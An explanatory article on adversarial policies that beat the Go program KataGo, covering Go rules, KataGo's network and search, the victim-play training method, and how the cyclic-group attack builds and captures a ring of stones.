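# Cyclic-group attacks on the Go program KataGo and how they work

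## Go, KataGo and what counts as an attack

A cyclic-group attack beats a strong Go program by leading it to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Go is a two-player board game in which each side tries to control more of the board than the other. Programs overtook the best human players in the second half of the 2010s. One of the strongest is KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. That program wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings too strong for any human to beat, but it loses to amateurs.

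### Stones, liberties and capture

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, or point, of a grid that normally has 19 lines each way. Black goes first, and either player may pass. Stones never move once played, but they come off the board when the opponent captures them.

Capture depends on liberties, which the British Go Association's *How to Play* defines as the empty points horizontally or vertically next to a stone or a solidly connected string of stones. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines share their liberties and are captured together. Go players call such a unit a string or a chain, and often use "group" more loosely for several strings lying close together. Researchers writing about KataGo's weakness mostly use "group" to mean the connected unit.

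Suppose Black has three stones in an L shape at C3, D3 and D4 (letters for columns, numbers for rows), with nothing else nearby. C3 touches the empty points B3, C2 and C4. D3 touches D2 and E3. D4 touches C4, D5 and E4. C4, in the crook of the L, appears twice, so the group has seven liberties, and White must fill all seven to capture it. Once White has filled six, the group is in atari, which means that White can take all three stones on the next turn.

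A group becomes permanently safe, or alive, when it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but the first stone played inside would have no liberties and capture nothing, because the other eye would still be open. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes and is surrounded by living enemy stones. Human players usually leave dead stones on the board instead of capturing them, and agree to remove them at the end of the game.

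When two surrounded groups are next to each other and neither has two eyes, each can survive only by capturing the other first. Players predict the result of this capturing race by counting liberties. In the simplest case, if each side has four liberties, whoever moves first wins. With four against five, the side with four loses even if it moves first. A player who miscounts by one can therefore lose a group of any size. Some races end in seki, a local stalemate in which neither side can attack without losing its own stones.

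Ko is a position in which the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. The ko rule forbids immediate recapture, so a player who wants to recapture must first play elsewhere, ideally with a threat that the opponent has to answer.

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi, usually about seven. Wang and colleagues used 6.5. A weaker player can also start with up to nine handicap stones on the board, one for each grade of difference between the players. Amateur grades go from around 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward. Professionals have a separate dan scale.

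### Large rings and small ones

A cyclic group is a connected group of stones that forms a closed loop around enemy stones. Most groups are shaped, on a large scale, like trees, with branches that end without rejoining the group.

Ordinary eyes are also surrounded by rings of stones. Eight stones around one empty point form a closed loop, but the loop fits inside a 3×3 square and contains no enemy group. In a comment on an online discussion of the attack, Wu argued that KataGo should have no trouble with loops of this size, since a few layers of its network can cover the whole shape and its training games contain many of them. By contrast, Wu guessed that large cyclic groups that are not already safe for some other reason arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and tends to make the Go news.

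A large loop also changes which eyes are real. Go players call an eye false when the stones around it are not all connected, because the opponent can threaten one part and force the owner to fill the space. In a ring, the stones on either side of such a point may be connected around the loop, so no part can be captured separately and the eye is real. A group that lives this way is called a two-headed dragon. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, opened by the user luigi, Wu wrote that tests a couple of years earlier had already shown two other programs, Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, having great trouble with cyclic groups. A program that steered games towards such groups first appeared in 2022.

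### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with search. The network takes in the position of the stones, the last few moves, the rules in force and some hand-designed features, a few of which describe liberties. Its policy head assigns a probability to each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance that the player to move will win.

Wu added further outputs to the network, mainly to speed up training. They predict who will own each point at the end of the game, the final score, and the opponent's reply. Wu included the ownership output because errors in predicted ownership show which region of the board the network misjudged, which a win or loss alone does not. When Wu removed the ownership and score targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. KataGo doesn't use the ownership or reply predictions to choose moves. The score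 prediction has some influence, since the search gives weight to winning by more points as well as to winning.

The network is convolutional, which matters for the later discussion of rings. At each point of the board it holds a list of numbers, called channels. A 3×3 convolution recomputes the list at each point from the lists at that point and the eight points around it, diagonals included, so each such layer carries information only one point further. KataGo's first layer uses a 5×5 square and carries it two points. Information about a stone ten points away therefore arrives at the ninth layer, and information takes 17 layers to get from one edge of a full-sized board to the other.

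A big KataGo network has enough layers to do this several times over, so distance alone doesn't stop the information from getting through. But some of it can be lost along the way, because each layer has its own weights, which training adjusts separately, and passes on only a summary of what it received. Wu compares the process to a "game of telephone".

Global pooling is the one exception to the neighbour-only rule. In two or three blocks of the networks that Wu described in 2019, this step takes the average and maximum of certain channels over the whole board and feeds the results back to every point. This can spread a general fact, such as that one side is far ahead. But pooling is poorly suited to conveying the layout of a particular group, because an average or maximum does not preserve the locations of its inputs.

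The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step begins at the current position and walks down the tree, at every position taking the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average estimated result of the positions already explored beneath that move, *P(c)* is the probability the policy head gave it, and *N(c)* is the number of earlier steps that went through it. The sum runs over all moves available at that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When the walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree, KataGo adds it, evaluates it with the network, and updates the averages above it. When the search ends, KataGo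 generally plays the move that the most steps went through.

The number of visits is how many such steps KataGo performs for a move. With one visit, KataGo does no search and takes the move straight from the policy head. More visits build a deeper and wider tree, but both terms of the formula still depend on the network's output. If the value head rates a doomed group as safe, the search will expose the error only when the tree reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game.

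KataGo trains without human games. It starts with random play and learns by playing against itself, which is called self-play. The policy head learns to match the moves that the search chose, and the value head learns to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes this loop as what drives improvement in all programs of this type. Wu's original run took 19 days and 4.2 million games. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games.

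Self-play trains the network only on the kinds of position that its own games produce. To broaden that range, Wu varied the board size, komi and rules in KataGo's training, included handicap games, and used unusual openings in 5% of games. None of these measures was aimed at large rings, and if Wu's estimate of how often large rings occur is right, the training included few positions where the outcome depended on judging one correctly.

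### How strong Latest was

The main target was the network b40c256-s11840935168, which Wang and colleagues call Latest. It has 40 blocks of layers and 256 channels, and it was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time of their main experiments. Some larger networks existed and may have been up to 150 rating points stronger, but they had played too few rated games to be sure.

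Wang and colleagues estimate how Latest compares with humans in two ways. The first uses rankings on the online server KGS, where three bots running a slightly weaker KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, among players from the European top 100. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, therefore puts Latest without search at the level of those players. Online ranks are a rough guide, because people concentrate less than in tournaments, some may cheat by consulting a program, and anyone can play a bot repeatedly until they find a way to beat it.

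The second route is a chain of Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. It starts with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals when it searched 80,000 positions per move. Wang and colleagues assume that it would beat the best living player, who was rated 3845, at least 90% of the time, which puts ELF at 4245 or higher. A later version of ELF was about 150 points stronger, which gives 4395, and the best network from Wu's 2019 paper was roughly as strong as that version.

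Wang and colleagues then played Latest, without search, against a network comparable to that one using 1,600 visits. Latest won 27 games out of 3,200, a deficit of about 823 points. Raising the opponent from 1,600 to 80,000 visits would add an estimated 834 more. Subtracting both from 4395 leaves Latest without search at about 2738, the level of a weak professional. (The main text of the same paper calls it "competitive with top professionals", which the appendix does not bear out.)

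Latest's estimated rating rises quickly with search. With eight playouts (search steps) per move, it is rated about 3063, within the world's top 500. It passes the best human at around 128 playouts and reaches roughly 4500 at 512, which implies winning about 98% of games against a human rated 3845. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold for a later KataGo network at 64 visits.

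The exact figures deserve little weight. The first step assumes a 90% win rate, but as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, 20 wins out of 20 establish with 95% confidence only that the true rate was above about 83%. The remaining steps assume that Elo is transitive, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The attack itself clearly violates that assumption. Still, the chain includes only opponents who were trying to play good Go, and in such games it is fair to call Latest superhuman with a few hundred visits. Most of the experiments use far more visits, so even an error of several hundred Elo points would not make the victim an ordinary player.

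### What the attacker may do

Wang and colleagues call the program under attack the victim and the program trained to beat it the adversary. The adversary can place stones or pass, like any other player. It cannot edit the board or alter the input to the victim's network, and it has to win under the rules the victim was configured to play. Those rules were a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, a simple set made for computers, and KataGo had trained on them at least as often as on any alternative.

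Lan and colleagues, working at the same time, allowed the attacker to do more. They showed that KataGo with fewer than 50 visits would play badly if someone added two well-chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that the altered move history makes it look as if KataGo had chosen a poor move on its previous turn, and that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves could simply make it resign. The objection seems right for practical threats, since a real opponent has to reach a weakness through legal play to exploit it.

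The victim's weights do not change during the attack, so it learns nothing from one game to the next. This is also how people normally use a downloaded program. The attacker has grey-box access, meaning it can submit any position to the victim's network and read the outputs, but it cannot inspect the weights or, as Tseng and colleagues specify, compute gradients through them. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so the attackers chose to use less access than they could have had.

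Go is too complex for perfect play, so every program must have weaknesses, and one could always beat KataGo by training a better KataGo for longer. A win alone therefore does not count as an attack. Wang and colleagues also measure how much computation the adversary needs, and they look for a circle of results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. A program that was simply better at Go would not produce such a circle, but the cyclic adversary does. It beats KataGo, yet over more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS it settled at around 17 kyu, the rank of a novice.

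## How the adversary was trained

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary with a modified version of KataGo's own training program. In self-play, both players use the same network and both improve. Wang and colleagues replaced one player with a finished KataGo network that never changed, so the other could improve only by getting better at beating that network. Gleave and others had already trained attackers against fixed opponents in 2020, in simulated robotics, where the victims performed below human level. For Go, Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's tree search but adapted it so that the attacker could consult its opponent's network.

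### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues call this arrangement victim-play. The adversary plays games against the victim, and its network trains only on positions where it was the adversary's turn. The policy head learns to reproduce the moves it trains on, so including the victim's turns would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo. The rest of the training loop is the same as KataGo's.

The adversary's network has six blocks and 96 channels, compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels for Latest. Evaluating one position takes it about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 33 billion for Latest. The adversary searches 600 visits per move, close to the number KataGo used in its own training. Wang and colleagues switched off several features that make KataGo a versatile teaching tool, including handicap games and random changes to komi. They kept its mix of board sizes, from 7×7 to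 19×19, with 35% of games on the full board.

The adversary started training from random weights. The rules of the attack did not allow copying the victim's weights, and Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would encourage exploration. An adversary that began as a copy of KataGo might simply have become a somewhat better Go player.

A random network loses almost every game against a competent one. If it learned only from wins and losses, it would have little to distinguish its better moves from its worse ones. KataGo's extra outputs, which predict the score and who owns each point on the board, solve part of this problem. Suppose the adversary loses one game by 150 points and another by 60. The value head gets the same training target for both games, but the score and ownership outputs get different targets, and the ownership targets show which areas of the board the adversary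 held. The network can therefore learn a good deal about Go before it wins any games.

### Searching with a model of the victim

The search needed a larger change. Ordinary MCTS assumes that the opponent wants the opposite of what the searching player wants and judges positions in the same way. With all values measured from the searching player's side, the walk down the tree follows the formula given earlier on that player's own turns. On the opponent's turns it does the opposite, taking the move *c* with the lowest value of

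$$V(c)-1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'}N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

In self-play, it is reasonable to assume that the opponent would choose the same moves as the player searching, because both are the same network. If an adversary searched this way, its search would predict that KataGo would refute every trap the adversary itself could refute, so the adversary would rarely set one.

Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS, drops the assumption. In the basic version, called A-MCTS-S for "sample", the adversary's turns work as before. When the walk reaches a position where the victim is to move, the program runs the victim's network on it and picks a move at random according to the policy head's probabilities. If the policy head gives a blunder 90% probability, about nine walks in ten continue through the blunder.

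A-MCTS-S also changes the averages. Each position *x* in the tree gets a weight *w(x)*, and the value of a move becomes

$$V(c)=\frac{\sum_x w(x)\,v(x)}{\sum_x w(x)},$$

where the sum runs over all positions beneath the move and *v(x)* is the estimate for each one. The weight is 0 for an unfinished position with the victim to move and 1 for everything else. The visit counts in the selection rule use the same weights. This fits the way the network trains: the adversary's value head has seen only positions where the adversary is to move, so there is little reason to trust its estimates for the others. A finished game has a known result, so it counts in full whoever would have moved next.

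### One trap, two valuations

A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. The adversary is considering a move that threatens a large group. The move leads to position A, where the victim can either defend, leading to position B and a loss for the adversary, or play elsewhere, leading to position C and a win for the adversary. For simplicity, suppose that either reply ends the game. Suppose also that the adversary's value head gives it a 0.4 chance of winning from A, and that its policy head rates the two replies as equally likely, while the victim's policy head gives the defence 10% and the blunder 90%.

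The first walk adds A to the tree, and 20 more pass through A. Under the ordinary rule, 18 of those 20 go to the defence and two go to the blunder, only because it has been explored so little. Under A-MCTS-S, on average two go to the defence and 18 to the blunder.

| Position | Value for the adversary | Count in ordinary MCTS | Count in A-MCTS-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: victim to move | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
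| B: victim defends | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| C: victim plays elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Average for the trap | | 2.4 / 21 ≈ 0.11 | 18 / 20 = 0.90 |

If the adversary also has a quiet move worth 0.3, ordinary MCTS will choose that move, while A-MCTS-S will choose the trap. With more walks, ordinary MCTS's value for the trap falls towards zero, which is correct against a perfect opponent. A-MCTS-S's value stays near 0.9, which is the adversary's actual chance of winning against this victim if the victim plays directly from its policy head.

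### More exact models, and what they cost

That proviso fails in two ways, the smaller of which comes from symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, but a neural network can give slightly different outputs for the eight versions. When KataGo plays without search, and at the first position of any search, it averages the policy over several of them. A-MCTS-S uses only one version. A-MCTS-S++ also averages, which can require up to eight times as much computation to simulate the victim. In Wang and colleagues' tests against a victim with 4,096 visits, it did no better than A-MCTS-S.

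The larger discrepancy arises when the victim searches. In the example, a victim with a few hundred visits might well find the defence instead of playing its policy head's first choice, and the trap would then be worth close to zero. A-MCTS-R (for "recursive") therefore runs a complete search for the victim at every victim position in the adversary's tree. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 needs around 2.5 million visits for one move. The prediction can still be wrong, because KataGo's search has some randomness.

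Wang and colleagues therefore trained with A-MCTS-S, even against victims that searched heavily. The adversary's look-ahead treated those victims as if they did not search. But the victims did search in the actual games, and the value head learned from the results, so it learned to rate positions lower when they led to traps that a searching victim escaped.

The finished adversary missed some wins because of this shortcut. Against Latest with a million visits, it lost nine of 50 games, and in five of those it had a winning position at some point. Wang and colleagues returned to the last winning position in each of the five and tried A-MCTS-R with different amounts of simulated search. It found a winning move in all five, needing ten simulated visits in two positions, 100 in one, 10,000 in one and 100,000 in one. A rough simulation is thus often enough, and at 100 simulated visits it adds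 about 60,000 visits per move, little compared with the victim's million. Wang and colleagues also propose A-MCTS-VM, which would use less compute by training a separate copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim plays with search. Copying the network requires its weights, which grey-box access does not include.

### The curriculum

A random network can learn only so much from lost games, so the adversary also needs opponents it can sometimes beat. Wang and colleagues take these from KataGo's public archive, which keeps networks from every stage of KataGo's training. They number these checkpoints in order (cp39, cp127 and so on), with Latest as number 505. They start the adversary against a weak checkpoint and move to the next when the adversary's win rate passes a threshold. Once it can beat Latest playing without search, they begin to raise Latest's number of visits.

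The run that produced the cyclic adversary had 28 steps:

| Victims | Search | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Six checkpoints from cp39 (6 blocks) to cp127 (20 blocks) | None | 50% |
| Checkpoints 200, 300, 400 and 469, then Latest (all 40 blocks) | None | 50% |
| Latest | 2 visits, rising to 131,072 | 75% |

The visits doubled at every step of the last stage except in the middle, where they went from 1,024 to 1,600 and then to 4,096. The first victim, cp39, uses a network the same size as the adversary's and comes from very early in KataGo's training.

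Judging by the win rates during training, the curriculum seems to have moved the adversary from exploiting one set of weaknesses to exploiting another, rather than making it generally better at Go. What it first learned against cp39 worked poorly against cp127 and Latest. The version that eventually beat Latest did well against cp127 but badly against cp39, the weakest of the three. An adversary that was improving at Go in general would have kept beating cp39. The adversary's style of play changed several times before it settled on capturing rings.

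### The first result: an early pass

The cyclic adversary was the second attack. Wang and colleagues published the first in November 2022 and later named it the pass-adversary. It faced only victims without search. Its curriculum began at cp127, about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and went up to Latest, with a threshold of 50% throughout. The strongest version won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest.

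The adversary takes one corner and scatters a few stones through the rest of the board, where the victim is overwhelmingly strong. When the victim passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a player scores for stones on the board and for empty areas that touch only that player's stones. The adversary's corner contains no victim stones, so the empty points there count for the adversary. The victim's much larger area contains adversary stones that the victim never captured, so the empty points there count for neither player.

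To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues examined 250 games. The victim passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, the victim's value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and its score output predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's value head, from a far smaller network, predicted a 98.6% chance of winning on its second-to-last move, close to the 98.8% of games the adversary won. A neural network can evidently evaluate such positions after training on them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network evaluated them wrongly because similar positions don't occur in self-play.

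Even a simple hand-written program that plays random legal moves as near the edge as possible won 45% of its games as White against Latest without search, though komi accounted for most of those wins. A little search stopped the trained attack. When the victim used eight visits, A-MCTS-S won only 15% of its games, although the more exact A-MCTS-R still won 88%. At 16 visits A-MCTS-R won 8%, and from 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

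### The dispute over the rules

Many Go players thought that the pass-adversary had not really beaten KataGo. In the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several commenters pointed out that two humans who stopped at the same position would remove the scattered stones as dead, which would give KataGo a huge win. On this view, KataGo passed, as a human would, because it had already won and further moves would gain nothing. The adversary won because of a scoring method that exists because computers have difficulty identifying dead stones. Some commenters also suspected that KataGo had trained under more human-like rules than the ones that decided the match.

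One of the researchers replied in the thread that the adversary did win through a technicality, but "a technicality that KataGo was trained to be aware of". KataGo trains under many rule sets. Wu estimated that the one used in the experiment made up a few per cent of its training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting near-identical variants. KataGo can be set to pass early as a courtesy to human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had turned such options off.

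Part of the argument was about a difference between KataGo's rules and the original Tromp–Taylor rules. KataGo's version automatically removes enemy stones inside pass-alive territory. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner always passed. Territory is pass-alive if pass-alive groups surround it and the opponent has no room to live inside. In the published games, the victim's surrounding groups were not pass-alive, so the removal rule did not apply. According to the researcher's reply, KataGo would have lost those games under every area-scoring rule set it had ever supported.

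KataGo's behaviour with search also counts against the idea that it was playing by different rules. With a few dozen visits it stopped passing, because the search reached the position after two passes and found that it was a loss. If KataGo had been playing to win under human scoring, more visits would not have stopped it from passing.

The commenter who first raised the objection added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had seemed. Another participant accepted the point about the rules but still doubted that the result revealed a fault. Self-play could in principle have taught the network when a pass is dangerous, but such positions may come up too rarely for it to learn. KataGo's policy head is meant to suggest moves for a search, and hardly anyone runs KataGo with so few visits. That reply seems right about the practical importance of the pass-adversary, and Wu was untroubled by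 the attack for much the same reason. The pass-adversary shows an error in the network's output, but normal use of the program corrects it.

### The pass-alive defence and the second run

Wang and colleagues wanted an attack that did not depend on passing, so they almost never let the victim pass. Their pass-alive defence, a few lines of code that run after KataGo's search, sets the probability of a pass to zero unless the victim has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. It also stops the victim from playing inside that territory. Otherwise, a victim that could not pass might fill in its own liberties until its safe groups were no longer safe.

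The defence barely affected KataGo's strength. Latest with the defence won 456 of 1,000 games against Latest without it when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits. The pass-adversary lost all 1,600 of its test games against the defended victim, which confirmed that the adversary had no other way to win. The defence is less attractive as a fix for ordinary users because it makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided.

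The defense also creates a weakness. In a seki the correct move is often to pass, but the defended victim cannot pass and has to destroy its own position. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, undefended Latest passes and wins by 8.5 points, while defended Latest plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. They discovered the problem when a different adversary, started from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint, learned to set up such sekis repeatedly. That adversary beat the defended victim but lost to the undefended one.

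With the defence in place, Wang and colleagues ran victim-play again from random weights, using the longer curriculum, and this produced the cyclic adversary. To check that it was not exploiting the patch, as had happened with seki, they tested it against undefended Latest. It won all 1,000 games when Latest played without search, and 97.3% when Latest had 4,096 visits. None of its wins used the passing trick. The defence therefore shaped what the adversary learned by closing off an easier way to win, but the weakness it found is in KataGo itself. A participant in the online thread noted that the complaint about technicalities no longer applied, since KataGo was now making a serious blunder on the board.

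### What the training cost

Wang and colleagues measure training computation in V100 GPU-days, each equal to the work one Nvidia V100 graphics processor does in a day. They used newer processors and converted the totals based on how fast each type generated games.

| Training run | V100 GPU-days | Share of Latest's total | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 92,000 |
| Cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 14.0% | 1.01 million |
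| Latest | at least 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million |

Training the cyclic adversary took 14% of the compute used to train Latest, but less than 2% as many games. Games take more compute when the victim uses more visits, and the curriculum ended with victims that used 131,072 visits per move. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of Latest's total, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against defended Latest with 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days (7.6%), it won 94%. The remaining GPU-days, about a thousand, raised its win rate against this victim only to 95.7%, but by then the curriculum was aimed at victims with much more search.

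The percentages depend on the figure for Latest, which is an estimated lower bound. According to KataGo's records, the last run before volunteers took over the training on their own machines used 6,730 GPU-days. Latest trained on about 2.36 times as much data as the best network from that run, so Wang and colleagues multiplied the GPU-days by the same factor. They argue that the later data took more compute per position, because the volunteers used larger networks and deeper searches, which would make the true total higher and the adversary's share lower. But KataGo saves network evaluations and reuses them when a position comes up again. If the later training reused many more of them, it could have taken less compute than estimated.

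An attacker who starts from scratch therefore needs substantial compute, though far less than it would take to train a rival KataGo. The estimate excludes the compute used to train the victims, which the attacker gets for free. Later adversaries started from the cyclic adversary's weights, so the compute they needed was different.

### A similar attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They wanted to measure how badly a program can lose to an opponent that is trying to exploit it. Measuring this exactly requires the best possible response to the program's play, which nobody can compute for a game as large as Go. But once the program's behaviour is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a good response. The best possible response would do at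 least as well as the one found, so the result is a lower bound on the program's weakness.

The ISMCTS-BR algorithm also handles games with hidden information, such as poker, by sampling the cards an opponent might hold. Go has no hidden information, so the algorithm reduces to a tree search that uses the opponent's policy to choose moves on the opponent's turns. Like A-MCTS-S, it modeled the opponent with only the policy head, even though the real opponent searched.

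The target in Go was a reproduction of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, with 800 search steps per move. An attacker trained directly against it won about 20% of its games, and about 40% against a variant with a differently trained value head. Timbers and colleagues then introduced a curriculum in which the opponent's search rose from one step to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. With this curriculum, they report results of around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same curve as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it with the full 800 steps. Both readings show a large improvement, which suggests that gradually increasing the search also contributed much to the success of the attack on KataGo.

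Wang and colleagues' curriculum varied the victim's network as well as its search. Timbers and colleagues did not patch their victim and attack it again. Their victim was also probably weaker than KataGo. It is proprietary and has never played KataGo or a human, so Wang and colleagues could estimate its strength only through chains of comparison with other programs. Two chains gave estimates between 3174 and 3813, depending on the starting program and its assumed strength, on the scale where the best human stood at 3845. A third placed it slightly above Lee Sedol, the professional who lost to an earlier DeepMind program in 2016.

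## How a ring of stones is built and captured

The cyclic adversary nearly always wins through one large capture late in the game. Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur and the Go expert among Wang and colleagues, annotated a typical example. KataGo plays Black, with the pass-alive defence and 1,600 visits per move. White is a version of the adversary saved about nine-tenths of the way through its training, and it wins by 83.5 points after 298 moves, according to *Game analysis*, a page on the team's website.

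### One game, move by move

White opens badly. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. The estimate is sound at this point, since a strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. Its eye space, the area where it could make eyes, is a 2×2 square. Go players call this shape a square four and regard it as dead because if White plays on one corner of the square to make two eyes, Black can prevent it by playing on the opposite corner. A human would judge these stones lost, as KataGo does. But they stay on the board with several liberties, and Black does not treat capturing them as urgent.

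Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge. These stones secure narrow strips along the sides and leave the centre to Black.

At move 74, White begins to build a wall around the black stones that enclose the dead white group. The wall takes more than 100 moves, during which White leads Black to join those stones into a ring. The dead white group ends up in the middle, with Black's ring around it and White's wall around the ring.

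A human who saw White building the wall would reconsider whether the stones in the middle are dead. They are dead only if the ring around them survives, and White is cutting the ring off from the rest of Black's stones. Unless the ring can make two eyes or break out, Black has to capture the inside group before White captures the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, perhaps because it counts the ring's liberties more than once.

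Black's last chance comes at move 189. A simple move would save the ring and win the game by a huge margin, and Pelrine thinks even someone with only a few months' experience might find it. KataGo plays a different move, and after that nothing can save the ring. (Wang and colleagues attribute move 189 to the adversary in their text, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and in their diagram caption they treat it as KataGo's mistake.) The game lasts another 109 moves, but Black is too far behind to recover.

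In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until very late and often collapses one move before the capture, but sometimes it swings back and forth. *Game analysis* includes a second game, in which KataGo plays White with 4,096 visits and gets into a ko fight. Its estimate is 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It falls below 1% again at move 266, returns to 99% at move 268, and drops for good at move 272, one move before Black captures the group. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are never as extreme. KataGo's search seems to have found the danger on some turns and missed it on others.

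### The recipe

Wang and colleagues reduce the attack to three steps. The attacker sets up an inside group and allows or tempts KataGo to surround it, surrounds the resulting ring, and then makes the capture certain before KataGo reacts. Throughout, the attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The ring that KataGo misjudges is made of its own stones, though press accounts could make this unclear. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, for example, describes the outer wall, a loop of Pelrine's stones around KataGo's.

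KataGo can lose the ring long before any stones come off the board, as a made-up capturing race shows. Suppose the ring has eight liberties, the inside group has five, they share none, and it is KataGo's turn. KataGo needs five moves to capture the inside group, and the attacker can fill only four of the ring's liberties before then. KataGo can play elsewhere three times and still win, because both groups then have five liberties and it is KataGo's turn. If it plays elsewhere a fourth time, the ring drops to four liberties and KataGo loses the race by one move. The attacker still needs four more moves to capture the ring, so a search that looks only two or three moves ahead will not detect the loss.

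Real positions are more complicated because the ring may be able to make an eye, run away or capture part of the wall. The attack can still work when a competent defender could initially save the ring, because KataGo must react at some point and usually doesn't.

The inside group does not have to be alive. The blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises human attackers to give it just enough eye space to live, and suggests that KataGo misjudges groups that encircle live groups. But in the annotated game, the inside group was dead by normal standards and the attack still worked. A participant in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* noticed early on that such stones take up liberties inside the ring and can survive long enough for the attacker to fill the remaining liberties from outside.

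The order of the steps can vary too. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, describes a game by a later adversary that specialises in very large rings. The adversary lays out the inside group by move 63 and starts surrounding KataGo's stones in earnest around move 129, before they form a complete loop. KataGo closes the loop itself at move 198, and that move loses the group. Tseng and colleagues trained this and several other adversaries against strengthened versions of KataGo. They found that the attacks differed most in the inside group, which ranged from a four-stone diamond to a tangle of stones cutting each other off. They judge all of these about equally easy for a human to handle.

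### Why KataGo's lead helps the attacker

An attacker that plays badly for 70 moves falls far behind. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's lead makes it more likely to ignore moves in the centre, where it is already strong. White can then add stones to the wall one at a time without KataGo responding.

The search formula suggests another reason. When KataGo's estimated chance of winning is close to 100% after almost any move, the *V(c)* terms are nearly equal and have little effect on the search. The policy head and the visit counts then have more influence, but neither directs the search to a danger that the network has missed. The score still has some effect, but it wrongly favours a gain of a point or two at the edge over a move that protects an apparently safe ring, which seems to gain nothing. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the resulting play as the "somewhat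 slack moves" that AlphaGo made when it was far ahead.

A position from an adversary game fits the idea that a lopsided score scatters KataGo's search, though it is only one example. An OGS forum user found that after 5,000 visits, KataGo's preferred move had received only 2.7% of them. Wu warned that an analysis setting, which KataGo does not use in real games, might be spreading the search out. The user turned it off and reported that after 10,000 visits, every move on the board had still received at least 50.

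Some adversaries may lure KataGo into playing for small gains elsewhere on the board. *Iterated adversarial training*, also from the team's website, describes an adversary that builds very long groups on the second line. These groups offer KataGo many small but real gains, and in the annotated game it makes many moves along the left side while the adversary works on the wall. The page describes the benefit to the adversary as uncertain.

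The capture must also be large enough to overcome the lead. Under area scoring, each captured stone shifts the margin by about two points, because KataGo loses a point and the attacker gains one. The capture also saves the inside group and any part of the wall that stood in KataGo's territory. In one game from *Cyclic attack*, the team's collection of sample games, the adversary captures 56 stones and wins by 108.5 points against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits.

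An attacker who captures the group can still lose the game if the capture is too small. This happened to an amateur on the OGS forum who killed a large KataGo group without holding enough territory elsewhere, and to Pelrine in the one game he lost to a leading bot on KGS. If the capture fails, the attacker loses by a wide margin. In the eight sample games against KataGo with ten million visits, the adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

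### How training arrived at rings

The adversary learned to build rings without being told to look for them. To trace how, Pelrine sampled games at roughly every tenth of the training run, five against each of four victims: the early checkpoints cp39 and cp127 without search, Latest without search, and Latest with 4,096 visits. In every win he examined, the adversary captured something important that KataGo had misjudged, rather than winning simply because KataGo had played too cautiously.

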